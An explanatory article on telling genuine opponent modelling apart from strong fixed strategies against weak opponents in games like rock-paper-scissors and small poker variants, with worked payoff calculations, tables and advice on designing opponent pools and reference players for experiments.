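# Telling opponent modelling apart from strong default play against weak opponents

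## What is the difference between modelling an opponent and playing a strong default?

Opponent modelling means working out how another player behaves and choosing one's own moves to suit. Researchers often study it in games that two players repeat many times, such as rock-paper-scissors, the prisoner's dilemma and poker, because they can choose the opponents and count the winnings. However, a player can beat a weak opponent without having learned anything about that opponent, because some strategies are good enough to beat most weak players.

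In poker, players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (bet more), and if nobody folds, the better cards win the pot. A calling station is a player who calls too often and seldom folds. If somebody wins heavily against a calling station, we cannot tell from the winnings alone whether they modelled their opponent. They may have noticed the calling after a dozen hands, stopped bluffing and started betting more on their good cards. Or they may play like that against everybody, or use a sound all-purpose strategy that makes money from any careless player.

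*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) illustrates the difference with figures from Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. The opponent is a calling station, a program that never folds and never raises. Over 20,000 simulated hands, a strategy that took no account of its opponent won about 0.64 chips a hand. A player who knew the calling station's rule in advance could win 1.467 chips a hand. The all-purpose strategy therefore won less than half of what was possible, but 0.64 chips a hand is still a heavy win, and someone who saw only that score could easily think the strategy was modelling its opponent.

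Some older results are open to a similar doubt. In *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, Bard (2016) reviews poker programs that estimated an opponent's habits and played the best reply to the estimate. Bard points out that many of their successes came against weak opponents, including programs that always called or always raised. The winning programs did contain opponent models, but beating an always-call program was poor evidence of how good those models were.

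### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of the players, the moves available to each, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can end. A strategy assigns a probability to each legal move in every situation the player can distinguish. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, "always play Rock" is a strategy, and so is "play each move a third of the time". In poker, two deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards count as one situation, because the player cannot tell them apart.

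A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and so is rock-paper-scissors if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Let u(s, o) be the average payoff of strategy s against opponent o. A best response to o is any s that maximizes u(s, o). Against a player who always plays Rock, the best response is Paper, which earns 1 point a round. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent, which makes it the natural all-purpose choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, and the value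 is zero. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, the value for whoever acts first is −1/18 of a chip a hand. An equilibrium player therefore loses at most 1/18 of a chip a hand on average when acting first, and wins at least that much when acting second.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this kind of safety. It is the average amount the strategy loses per game to a best-responding opponent when the players alternate seats. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, while always playing Rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing Rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

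However, a safe strategy does not necessarily win. The player who chooses each move one-third of the time also averages zero against an opponent who always plays Rock, although playing Paper would win every round. Equilibrium play does better in poker, where the strategy that won 0.64 chips a hand from the calling station was an equilibrium strategy for Leduc.

Experiments rely heavily on scripted opponents, or bots, which are programs that play by a known rule, often with a deliberate weakness. Because experimenters know the rule, they can work out the best response and compare any player's winnings with the maximum possible.

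### Poker types

Poker players classify one another by how often they enter a hand and how they bet once they are in. Tight players fold most of their hands, while loose players stay in with almost anything. Passive players call, while aggressive players raise. Tight-aggressive play is the standard strong style. Loose-aggressive play can also make money, though its results swing widely. A tight-passive player is called a nit or rock, and a loose-passive player is called a calling station. Murgoci and colleagues add two extremes: the maniac, who raises at nearly every chance, and the folder, who folds whenever the rules allow. An over-folder is a milder version of the folder who folds too often when facing a bet.

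Each of these types is scripted as a table of probabilities. The Leduc maniac raises 95% of the time whatever its cards, and the folder folds 95% of the time when it can. A best response wins 2.37 chips a hand from the maniac, 1.09 from the folder and 0.52 from the rock. The names describe the tables only roughly. The nit, supposedly a passive player, raises 70% of the time when it holds a king in the first round of betting.

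### Five kinds of player

Players also differ in what they carry over from one round to the next, and opponent modelling depends on this. The differences show up against a rock-paper-scissors bot that plays Rock for fifty rounds and then Scissors for fifty.

A fixed strategy makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, whatever happened in earlier rounds or hands. It can still be complex. An equilibrium strategy for poker takes account of every card and bet in the current hand, but ignores all previous hands. Against the bot, a player who chooses each move one-third of the time breaks even on average throughout. A player who always plays Paper wins the first fifty rounds and loses the next fifty. At the halfway point, the Paper player's record is, if anything, better than that of a player who had to learn that the bot was playing Rock.

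A reactive rule sets the next move from the last round or two. A famous example is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move in the prisoner's dilemma. Another is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that has just won and otherwise switches. It stores only its last move and the result. Suppose it also shifts after a draw, and always chooses at random between the other two moves. Against an opponent that keeps playing Rock, it soon reaches Paper and stays there. When the opponent changes to Scissors, the rule goes two rounds on average without a win and then settles on Rock. It adapts very quickly without any estimate of the opponent.

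A generic online learner shifts towards the moves that have scored best. Hedge, one of several such algorithms that Bard describes, keeps a total G of what each of its own moves would have scored so far. It picks each move with probability proportional to e^(ηG), where η sets how strongly it favours the move with the highest total. After fifty Rocks the totals are +50 for Paper, 0 for Rock and −50 for Scissors. Each Scissors from the bot then adds 1 to Rock's total and takes 1 from Paper's. After twenty-five of them the two are level, and if the bot keeps playing Scissors, Hedge favours Rock. Algorithms of this family have proven limits on their regret, which here means how much less they score than the best single move in hindsight.

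A player with a predictive opponent model stores an estimate of how this opponent behaves. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define such a model as a function that takes in part of the history of play and returns a prediction, such as the opponent's next move or what type of player it is. In fictitious play, a classic example from 1951, the player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best response. After the opponent plays 50 Rocks and then n Scissors, the expected payoff is (50 − n)/(50 + n) for Paper and n/(50 + n) for Rock, so Rock becomes the better move once n passes 25.

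Hedge must switch moves at exactly that point, because a move's expected payoff against the counted frequencies is that move's running total divided by the number of rounds. With a large η, Hedge makes almost the same choices as fictitious play, even though only fictitious play has an opponent model.

Other models handle change better. A player who counts only the last five rounds switches moves after seeing Scissors twice. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts the ways of dealing with a changing opponent into five categories, including ignoring the change, forgetting old evidence and learning a model of the opponent. It notes that a player can reuse a learned model if the opponent returns to an old strategy. If the bot went back to Rock in round 101, a player who had kept a model of the first phase could use it again almost at once, whereas Hedge would need another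 fifty rounds for Paper's total to catch up with Rock's.

Finally, a player may also model what the opponent believes. Albrecht and Stone describe player A predicting player B by simulating B's decision, which requires a guess at what B expects A to do, and so on, until the calculation stops at a chosen depth with a simple assumption such as random play. The extra layers help when the opponent is also learning, but not against a bot that follows a timetable, which has no beliefs to model. Suppose the opponent switched to Scissors because it had been counting the player's Papers. A player who kept track of what the opponent expected could then play Rock in round 51, before the opponent had played Scissors at all.

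The depth of this reasoning seems modest in practice. Albrecht and Stone cite Camerer and colleagues, who fitted a model of this kind to a large body of human play and found an average depth of about 1.5. They also cite experiments with artificial players, in games including repeated rock-paper-scissors, where going deeper than two levels brought no significant benefit.

### Two senses of "opponent modelling"

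The phrase "opponent modelling" has two meanings. In the behavioural sense, a player models its opponent if its play fits that opponent and would change to fit a different one. In the mechanistic sense, a player models its opponent only if its play comes from an internal estimate of the opponent. Hedge can model an opponent in the behavioural sense but not in the mechanistic sense.

Researchers do not always use the word "modelling" in line with this distinction. Bard's method, "implicit modelling", keeps running estimates of how well each of several prepared strategies would do against the current opponent, and deliberately makes no estimate of how that opponent behaves. On the mechanistic reading, this is a generic online learner with a good set of options, although whoever prepared the options may have put a lot of knowledge about past opponents into them. Bard works this way because accurately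 estimating an opponent's whole strategy in full-sized poker can take far more hands than a match provides, and the estimate is an unnecessary step if the aim is to win.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, find the same split in the debate over whether language models have theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the answers people give, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. A lookup table of products would count as multiplication by the first standard but not by the second. Hu and colleagues also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by reaching for a red dot on its own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a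 red dot. The robot passes the test, but this is not evidence that it recognises itself.

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) make the best case for the behavioural sense. They argue that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, not by the method used to solve it. A player might predict an opponent perfectly from a cue that happens to track what the opponent is considering, without any description of the opponent's mind, and for practical purposes that player would lack nothing. They add that requiring an explicit model would make sense only if players with models could behave in ways that players without them could not, and in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) the two families of algorithm can express the same behaviour. They therefore measure regret against the best response, which is the total that the best response would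 have earned over all rounds minus what the player earned. By that measure, the one-third player does badly against always-Rock, however safe its strategy, and they report language models that played much like this while predicting Rock correctly.

The point about expressiveness is true of what algorithms could do in principle. But an experiment tests a player against only a few opponents, and two players who perform similarly against those may perform differently against the next one. For example, win-stay, lose-shift and the player who counts the last five rounds both do well against the Rock-then-Scissors bot. Against a bot that alternates Rock and Scissors, the counting player settles on Rock and wins half the rounds without losing any, while win-stay, lose-shift, under the same assumptions as before, loses about 0.29 points a round.

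Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, argue that better play is evidence of adaptation but does not by itself establish that a player models its opponent. They study repeated hide-and-seek with two choices, say left and right, in which the seeker wins by matching the hider. A seeker who gives left a 51% chance and a seeker who gives it 99% will both look left, so a player's results can improve while its forecasts remain poor. A crude reaction to recent rounds can also lead to the same choices as a real belief about the hider. They add that none of their own measures, taken alone, identifies the algorithm a player uses.

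The behavioural sense is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a program will beat a particular opponent. Predicting what it will do against an untested opponent is harder, and there the mechanism matters. A playing experiment does not observe the mechanism directly, but the moves, payoffs and sometimes forecasts it records can rule out particular explanations. Winning clearly in both halves against the Rock-then-Scissors bot rules out always playing Paper and playing each move a third of the time. It also rules out Hedge and fictitious play, which lose about as much to the first twenty-five Scissors as they win from the last twenty-five. Win-stay, lose-shift and counting the last five rounds remain possible, and a win against the alternating bot would then rule out win-stay, lose-shift. Even that would not prove that the winner has an opponent model, because a version of Hedge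 that kept totals for only the last five rounds could make almost the same choices as the counting player. A win of 0.64 chips a hand over the Leduc calling station rules out very little. A win of 1.4 chips a hand would rule out the equilibrium strategy, but not a fixed strategy designed to beat calling stations.

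## Why can a fixed strategy beat a weak opponent, and how do opposite weaknesses expose it?

A fixed strategy that beats calling stations is easy to design, because it only has to avoid bluffing. A small betting game shows how much a player can win this way without knowing anything about the opponent, and how a second opponent with the opposite weakness cancels the advantage.

### A game with one bet

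Two players each put 1 chip into the pot. One of them, the bettor, privately draws a card that is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser. The bettor can check, in which case the winning hand takes the pot, or bet 2 more chips. After a bet, the opponent either folds or calls by adding 2 chips.

Real poker hands are sometimes very similar to this. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* describes a hand of five-card stud in which each player has four cards face up and one hidden. One player shows a pair of kings. The other shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and wins only if the hidden card is a 4 or a 9, which would complete a straight. If the second player bets, the player with the kings has to decide whether to call the bet or fold.

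The bettor should always bet a winning card, because checking collects 2 chips while betting collects at least 2 and sometimes 4. The only remaining choice is how often to bluff, which means betting a losing card. Let b be the probability that the bettor bluffs when holding a losing card, and c the probability that the opponent calls a bet. The winnings below include the bettor's own ante, so subtracting 1 gives the profit.

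With a winner, the bettor collects the 2 chips in the pot and another 2 if the opponent calls, which averages 2 + 2c. With a loser, checking earns nothing. A bluff earns 2 when the opponent folds and costs 2 when the opponent calls, so it averages 2(1 − c) − 2c, or 2 − 4c. Each kind of card turns up half the time, so the bettor's average winnings per hand are

½(2 + 2c) + ½b(2 − 4c) = 1 + c + b(1 − 2c).

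Bluffing affects only the last term. If the opponent calls more than half the time, 1 − 2c is negative and bluffs lose money on average, so the best b is 0. If the opponent calls less than half the time, the best b is 1. At exactly half, bluffing makes no difference. Similarly, the opponent's calling rate makes no difference when b = ½, because the formula then gives 1.5 for any value of c. The equilibrium is therefore b = ½ and c = ½, and it gives the bettor 1.5 chips a hand, a profit of 0.5.

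Ferguson and Ferguson solve the game for any ante, bet and chance of a winner, and their solution gives the same numbers here. In *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, Friedman (1971) shows that an opponent facing a bet of 1 unit into a pot of K should call with probability K/(1 + K). That is one half for a bet the size of the pot and two-thirds for a bet of half the pot. An opponent who calls 60% of the time therefore calls too often against the larger bet and folds too often against the smaller one, so whether a player is a "calling station" or an "over-folder" depends on the bet size. The bet here is always the size of the pot, so the dividing line is one half.

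### Beating a caller without a model

A bettor who never bluffs wins 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 chips a hand against a calling station with c = 0.9, and 1.7 against a milder caller with c = 0.7. Both results beat the 1.5 that equilibrium play would earn. Neither requires any knowledge of the opponent, since the bettor might avoid bluffing simply out of timidity.

Never bluffing is the best response to every opponent who calls more than half the time, so a perfect opponent modeller would make the same bets as a timid player who never bluffs, and win the same amount. Their scores would not distinguish them, even after a million hands against each of a hundred different callers of this kind.

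Even quite bad play can win against an opponent who hardly ever folds. A player who bets every hand bluffs as often as possible, which is the worst possible bluffing rate against this opponent. The player still earns 1.1 chips a hand, because the opponent also calls the bets made with winning hands. Always checking earns 1.0, which only returns the ante.

### Adding an over-folder

Suppose each bettor now plays the station half the time and an over-folder, who calls only 10% of bets, the other half. The timid bettor still wins 1.9 from the station but only 1.1 from the over-folder, who would have folded to almost any bluff. The reckless bettor wins 1.1 from the station and 1.9 from the over-folder.

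| Bettor's strategy | Calling station (c = 0.9) | Milder caller (c = 0.7) | Over-folder (c = 0.1) | Average over station and over-folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Never bluff | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Bluff half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always bluff | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Every fixed bluffing rate b averages 1.5 against this counterbalanced pair. The bettor wins 1.9 − 0.8b against the station and 1.1 + 0.8b against the over-folder, so extra bluffing gains as much from the over-folder as it loses to the station. Checking some of the winning hands would only reduce the total. A bettor who never bluffs the station and always bluffs the over-folder averages 1.9, which is 0.4 more than the best fixed strategy.

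The score also measures how far a player adapts. If the bettor bluffs the station at rate b₁ and the over-folder at rate b₂, the average over the pair is

1.5 + 0.4(b₂ − b₁).

The average depends only on the difference between the two bluffing rates, not on the overall amount of bluffing. A bettor who averages 1.7 must be bluffing the over-folder 50 percentage points more often than the station. A bettor who mistakes each opponent for the other can average as little as 1.1, well below one who ignores both opponents' tendencies.

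Over enough hands for luck to even out, an average above 1.5 therefore shows that the bettor played differently against the two opponents. If the experimenter does not label the opponents, the bettor must have told them apart by how they played. A reactive rule such as "bluff if the opponent folded to the last bet" would also average above 1.5, so the result does not show that the bettor had an opponent model.

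Li (2018), in *Opponent Modeling and Exploitation in Poker Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a similar idea to train poker programs to adapt. Li argued that the training opponents should require different and preferably opposite counter-strategies. Two of Li's four bots closely resemble the pair above. The Scared Limper folds to almost any raise, so the right response is to raise with any hand. The Calling Machine stays in until the cards are shown, so the right response is to bet strong hands heavily and never bluff.

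### The value of knowing the opponent

The same comparison works for any game and any set of opponents. Suppose a player meets opponent oᵢ with probability pᵢ. With u for average payoff, as before, the value of knowing the opponent is

V = Σ pᵢ maxₛ u(s, oᵢ) − maxₛ Σ pᵢ u(s, oᵢ).

The player picks the best strategy for each opponent separately in the first term, and the results are averaged. In the second, the player must pick one strategy for all of them. For the station and the over-folder, the two terms are 1.9 and 1.5. For the station and the milder caller, both are 1.8, so V is zero. V cannot be negative, because a player who knows the opponent can still use the best single strategy. It is zero exactly when some strategy is a best response to every opponent in the pool.

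We can find the second term by imagining a pooled opponent who draws one of the real opponents at random before each hand and plays that opponent's strategy. Any fixed strategy earns the same on average against the pooled opponent as it does across the real ones, so the best fixed strategy is the best response to the pooled opponent. Pooling the station and the over-folder gives an opponent who calls half the time, which is the equilibrium calling rate. A player who cannot tell the two apart is in effect facing an equilibrium caller, which is why all bluffing rates earned the same.

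Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, prove the averaging rule for games with a single decision. In these games, an action's value against a mixture of opponents is the average of its values against each opponent, weighted by how likely each opponent is. They use this to build responses to new mixtures from responses already learned against individual opponents, without further training.

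A fixed strategy is harder to expose in longer games, because the opponent's early moves give clues about who it is. Suppose a hand has two rounds of betting, and each opponent calls every bet at its usual rate, 0.9 or 0.1. The pooled opponent calls the first bet half the time, but nine out of ten of those calls come from the station, so after a first call the chance of a second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A fixed strategy can exploit this by not bluffing again in a hand once the opponent calls its first bluff.

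An experimenter who averaged the two bots' probability tables would miss this and tune the fixed strategy to an opponent who also calls the second bet half the time. That strategy would generally earn less than the best fixed strategy, and the shortfall would look like a benefit of opponent modelling. Smith and colleagues use the clues by adding a classifier that estimates from the current observation which opponent is playing. With the classifier, their method did better on average than training directly against the mixture, though its results varied more.

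Decision theorists call V the expected value of perfect information. It is the average payoff to somebody who learns the true state before choosing, minus the average payoff of the best choice made without that knowledge. Here the unknown state is the opponent's identity, so a bettor facing the counterbalanced pair should pay up to 0.4 chips a hand for a reliable tip about it. If a tip is right with probability q, and q is at least one half, acting on it gains 0.4(2q − 1) chips a hand, so a tip that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.24 chips a hand.

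Knowing the opponent is also worth less if the pool is lopsided. If the bettor meets the station in three hands out of four, never bluffing averages 1.7, and knowing the opponent adds only 0.2. The gain is also small if the two opponents are equally common but the over-folder is milder and calls 30% of bets. Never bluffing then averages 1.6, and choosing the best response to each opponent averages 1.8.

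### Playing the right strategy against the wrong opponent

Riemer and colleagues propose a different measure of how much a task rewards adapting. They draw two opponents independently from the pool and play the best response to the first against the second. The measure is the average regret per round relative to the best response to the second opponent.

Their example is rock-paper-scissors against three bots, each of which always plays the same move. If the first bot drawn is the Rock bot, the player uses Paper against the second. Paper wins if the second is also the Rock bot, so there is no regret. The player ties instead of winning against the Paper bot, a regret of 1, and loses instead of winning against the Scissors bot, a regret of 2. The average regret is 1.0 a round. The value of knowing the opponent is also 1.0, since the best responses win every round and every fixed strategy averages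 zero over the three bots.

The two measures also agree for the station and the over-folder. Half the time both draws give the same opponent and there is no regret. Otherwise the regret is 0.8, so the average regret is 0.4.

They do not always agree. Let sᵢ be the best response to opponent oᵢ that the player uses. Written out, Riemer and colleagues' measure is

R = Σ pⱼ maxₛ u(s, oⱼ) − Σ pᵢ [Σ pⱼ u(sᵢ, oⱼ)].

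R has the same first term as V. The bracket is the fixed strategy sᵢ's average payoff against the whole pool, which can't exceed that of the best fixed strategy. R therefore never subtracts more than V does, so it is always at least as large as V. For example, suppose the pool contains only the Rock and Paper bots. The best fixed strategy is always Paper, which beats the Rock bot and draws with the Paper bot for an average of 0.5, so V is 0.5. Paper is also the best response to the Rock bot. The best response to the Paper bot is Scissors, which loses to the Rock bot and so averages zero over the two. R is therefore 1 − (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75.

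R and V differ because they compare the informed player with different players. R uses one who has fitted their play to an opponent drawn at random, and V uses one who has chosen the best all-purpose strategy. V is the relevant number for deciding whether a good score could have come from strong default play.

R can be positive even when a single strategy is best against everybody. If the two possible opponents are the station and the equilibrium caller, who calls half the time, never bluffing is a best response to both, so there is nothing to gain from telling them apart and V is zero. But every bluffing rate is a best response to the equilibrium caller, including always bluffing. If the calculation uses always bluffing as that best response, this costs 0.8 chips a hand whenever the second draw is the station, and R is 0.2.

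This can only happen when an opponent has several best responses, which is common in poker. The Leduc calling station never raises, so a best response to it can include any reply to a raise. A bad reply loses nothing against the calling station but can lose chips against a second opponent that does raise. One remedy is to choose the tied best response that does best against the whole pool. R then falls to zero whenever one strategy is best against all the opponents.

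### How much could a perfect model be worth?

The value of knowing the opponent depends on the pool of opponents. Borghetti (2008), in *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments*, looks for a measure that depends only on the game, so that a programmer could judge whether a certain kind of opponent model is worth building. Borghetti imagines an oracle that always correctly reveals either the opponent's hidden situation, its next action, or its policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions. Both players know what the oracle reveals. Borghetti solves the game with and without the oracle, assuming equilibrium play both times, and uses the difference in value as the measure.

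The main worked example is a card game in which each player puts in $1, draws a card, and decides at the same time as the other whether to bet another $1. If both bet, the higher card wins. In equilibrium, each player bets with an eight or better, and neither makes a profit on average. Seeing the opponent's card is worth about $0.24 a game, and knowing whether the opponent is about to bet is worth about $0.11. Knowing the opponent's policy is worth nothing, because an equilibrium player can announce it in advance without losing anything.

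Knowing a weak opponent's policy helps a player win more. Borghetti calculates that a player who knew that the opponent bet only with aces could win $0.70 a game. Knowing the policy adds less than that, because a sound default strategy would win some of the $0.70 too. For example, a player who bets with every eight or better also takes the antes when the ace-only player folds. For the same reason, a score of 1.9 against the calling station overstates what the bettor had learned.

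Small changes to a game can destroy the value of a prediction. In another of Borghetti's examples, one player secretly picks one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and the other guesses the result of the toss, winning a point if right and losing one if wrong. A guesser who knew which coin was coming would be right 90% of the time and gain 0.8 points a round on average. (The thesis gives 0.9, which is the chance of winning.) If a fair coin is added, the first player can pick it every time, and knowing the choice is then worth nothing. Adding luck to a game has a milder effect. In rock-paper-scissors, if chance replaces the opponent's move with a random one with probability p, a perfect prediction of the intended move is worth (1 − p) times the stake.

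Borghetti (2010), in *The Environment Value of an Opponent Model*, applies the method to a convoy that must choose between a short road and a long one. The enemy is equally likely to have zero, one or two ambush teams. A safe trip scores 1 on the short road and ½ on the long one, and an ambush scores −1. When each team succeeds half the time, the convoy averages 0.300 without intelligence about the enemy. Knowing whether there is an ambush on the short road raises the average to 0.416, and knowing the number of teams raises it to 0.395. If each team succeeds only a third of the time, knowing the number of teams is more useful.

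Borghetti describes the result as both an upper bound and a guaranteed minimum. It is an upper bound because it is the most that a perfect model can add against an equilibrium opponent. It is a minimum because a player with the oracle can secure the corresponding payoff against anyone, and may win more from somebody who plays badly.

These bounds are of little use for scripted opponents with deliberate weaknesses. The method assigns zero value to knowing an opponent's policy, but knowing which policy the opponent is using is worth 0.4 chips a hand against the counterbalanced pair. Borghetti sketches a version for a known mix of opponent types, and warns that its results hold only for that mix and partly reflect the opponents' weaknesses. However, the baseline in this version is a player who already has a best response to each type, so it measures the benefit of also seeing the opponent's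 card or next action and leaves out the benefit of finding out which type is playing. To get V, the baseline must be a single strategy played against the whole mix.

### Why poker is harder to interpret than rock-paper-scissors

In the betting game, the equilibrium bettor wins 1.5 chips a hand from the station, the over-folder and the perfect caller alike. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors also gets the same average result against every opponent. In both games, the opponent chooses among moves that an equilibrium player would also use, and choosing them in the wrong proportions doesn't worsen the opponent's average result against an equilibrium player.

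Other mistakes do lose chips to a fixed strategy. If the sound player is now the caller and calls half the time, a bettor who checks every winning hand takes only 1.0 chips a hand instead of 1.5. The caller gains half a chip a hand by playing as usual and does not need to notice the mistake. Larger poker games offer many more ways to make this sort of mistake, which is how the equilibrium strategy for Leduc could win so much from a calling station.

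Li's results show the same thing in a full-sized game, no-limit Texas hold'em. Li played the four training bots against Slumbot, a strong program based on approximate equilibrium play, and compared Slumbot's winnings with those of the programs that had evolved to adapt. The figures are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Opponent | Slumbot's winnings per hand | Adaptive programs' winnings per hand |
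|---|---|---|
| Scared Limper (folds to almost any raise) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Calling Machine (never folds) | 2.8 | 40.4 |
| Hothead Maniac (bluffs constantly) | 5.0 | 36.2 |
| Candid Statistician (bets according to its cards) | 4.5 | 9.8 |

Slumbot beat all four opponents without adapting its play to any of them. The adaptive programs won more from each, and the best of them clearly changed its play between opponents, raising 99% of the time in the first betting round against the Scared Limper and about 50% against the Calling Machine. Its memory was cleared before each match, so it could distinguish the bots only by how they played. But it had evolved against these same four bots, so it may only have needed to identify which one it was facing. The adaptive programs also lost about 0.43 big blinds a hand to Slumbot.

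Slumbot won 2.8 big blinds a hand from the Calling Machine, but the adaptive programs won more than fourteen times as much. Without that comparison, Slumbot's result would look like heavy exploitation. Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, provides similar evidence. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) describes an algorithm that starts with approximate equilibrium play, watches the opponent, and then switches to a best response. Against weak opponents, it won significantly more than the equilibrium strategy did when played throughout.

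Rock-paper-scissors is simpler, since a lasting profit at least rules out equilibrium play. In Ganzfried's example, an opponent has played Rock 25 times, Paper 60 times and Scissors 15 times. If those proportions continue, always playing Scissors earns 0.35 points a round. But a player who always chose Scissors out of preference would make the same profit without tracking the opponent's moves.

The three one-move bots remove this possibility. Any fixed mix of moves averages zero across them, so a player whose average stays above zero must be responding to the opponent. A single bot that repeats Rock, Paper, Scissors in order also works as a test. A player who chooses moves with the same probabilities every round breaks even against it, while one who spots the pattern wins every time. In poker, the score to beat is the best fixed strategy's average against the chosen opponents, rather than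 zero, and it has to be computed for anything larger than the betting game.

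## How should the opponents and the matches be built?

The design starts from a table with a row for each candidate strategy, a column for each candidate bot, and the average payoff u(s, o) in each cell.

### Choosing the two bots

In a small game, a computer can fill in the table for every strategy that never randomises. Kuhn poker has twelve situations, six in each seat, with two choices in each, which makes 4,096 such strategies. For any given pair of bots, at least one of these is a best fixed strategy. In a larger game, the table can cover only some strategies: the best response to each bot, the best response to the pooled opponent, the equilibrium strategy and a few common styles.

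The next step is to keep only pairs whose best responses conflict. Murgoci and colleagues publish the exact rules of their Kuhn bots, and two of these make a very good pair. Their maniac bets with a jack or a king and calls with a queen or a king. Their nit bets and calls only with a king. Against the maniac, a player should never bluff with a jack and should call bets with a queen. Against the nit, the player should do the opposite in both cases. Working through every deal in both seats gives these averages, in chips a hand:

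| Strategy | Against the maniac | Against the nit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response to the maniac | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Best response to the nit | −0.33 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Best fixed strategy for the pair | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Best response to each bot | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Knowing the opponent is worth about 0.17 chips a hand. The two bots also match in how much a player can win from them, which is 0.25 chips a hand with the best response and nothing with equilibrium play.

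Bots with opposite names can differ widely in how much a player can win from them. In the same set, a perfect player wins 1.0 chips a hand from the folder but only 0.375 from the calling station. An average of the winnings against those two mostly reflects play against the folder, so a player who learned to exploit only the folder would still look good.

### Disguising the bots and ordering the matches

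The bots should differ only in how they play. If one answers instantly and the other pauses for two seconds, a player who meets them several times can recognise them by their speed. They should have the same kind of neutral name, the same distribution of delays, and either no chat or the same chat. The player shouldn't learn which bot is at the table, or that there are only two. In the one-bet game, a player who knew that every opponent was either the station or the over-folder would be 90% sure which one it was after seeing it respond to a single bet.

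Bots also need some randomness. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three language models play five small games against four opponents. In 14 of the 60 combinations, the model saw the same position every time it played from a given seat, because the game had no chance events and the opponent never varied. Nobody could tell from those matches whether the model responded to anything. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes a simple remedy for rock-paper-scissors, which is to use two bots with contrasting reaction rules and have each follow its rule only 80% of the time.

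If the player trained or practised against the bots, the test should include variants it has never met, such as a calling station that calls 80% of bets and an over-folder that calls 20%. Otherwise the player may only be matching each opponent to a remembered one.

The order of the matches should be random, because players sometimes change strategy for reasons unrelated to the opponent. Suppose a bettor starts cautiously, gets bored halfway through the session and begins to bluff with every losing card. If the station always comes first, this bettor averages 1.9 chips a hand, the same as a perfect opponent modeller. If the over-folder always comes first, the bettor averages 1.1. Over equal numbers of both orders, the bettor averages 1.5, which is the appropriate score for a player who ignores the opponent.

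The experimenter also has to decide whether memory carries over from one opponent to the next. Clearing it tests whether the player can work out an unfamiliar opponent, while keeping it also tests whether the player notices that the opponent has changed or recognises one who has come back. A bettor who has just learned not to bluff the station may keep avoiding bluffs against the over-folder for some time, which would count against them even if they learn quickly. With programs, starting a new session solves this problem. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, split their poker matches between language models into separate 100-hand episodes and gave each model the history of the current episode only. People can't clear their memory, so with them it is best to use both orders of opponents equally often and to analyse each person's first match separately.

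### Reference players

A score is hard to interpret without the scores of players whose methods we know. Five such players are worth running against the same bots under the same rules.

The best fixed strategy comes first, since its average is the score to beat. The equilibrium strategy shows how much the bots give away to a sound player who isn't trying to exploit them. For example, a player who averaged 0.05 against the Kuhn pair would beat equilibrium play but still fall short of the best fixed strategy.

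In the betting game, a player can get most of the available gain with almost no memory. Over a long match, the reactive rule "bluff if the opponent folded to the last bet" bluffs about 5% of losing cards against the station and 82% against the over-folder. It averages 1.81 chips a hand, more than three-quarters of the way from 1.5 to 1.9. An experimenter who ran only the fixed strategies might easily attribute a score of 1.8 to careful study of the opponent.

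The top of the scale is the score of a player who knows the opponent's rule, and computing the best response to that rule gives this score exactly. Telling the player under test the rule is also useful, because a player who still averages 1.5 after hearing that the opponent folds 90% of the time has trouble using the information, not just finding it.

The remaining reference player is a generic online learner. Its score shows how much a player can win without an opponent model. Because we know this player learns, its score also shows whether the experiment can detect learning. If the player shows no gain, the experiment could not have detected learning in any player, either because the match is too short or because the measure does not capture the improvement.

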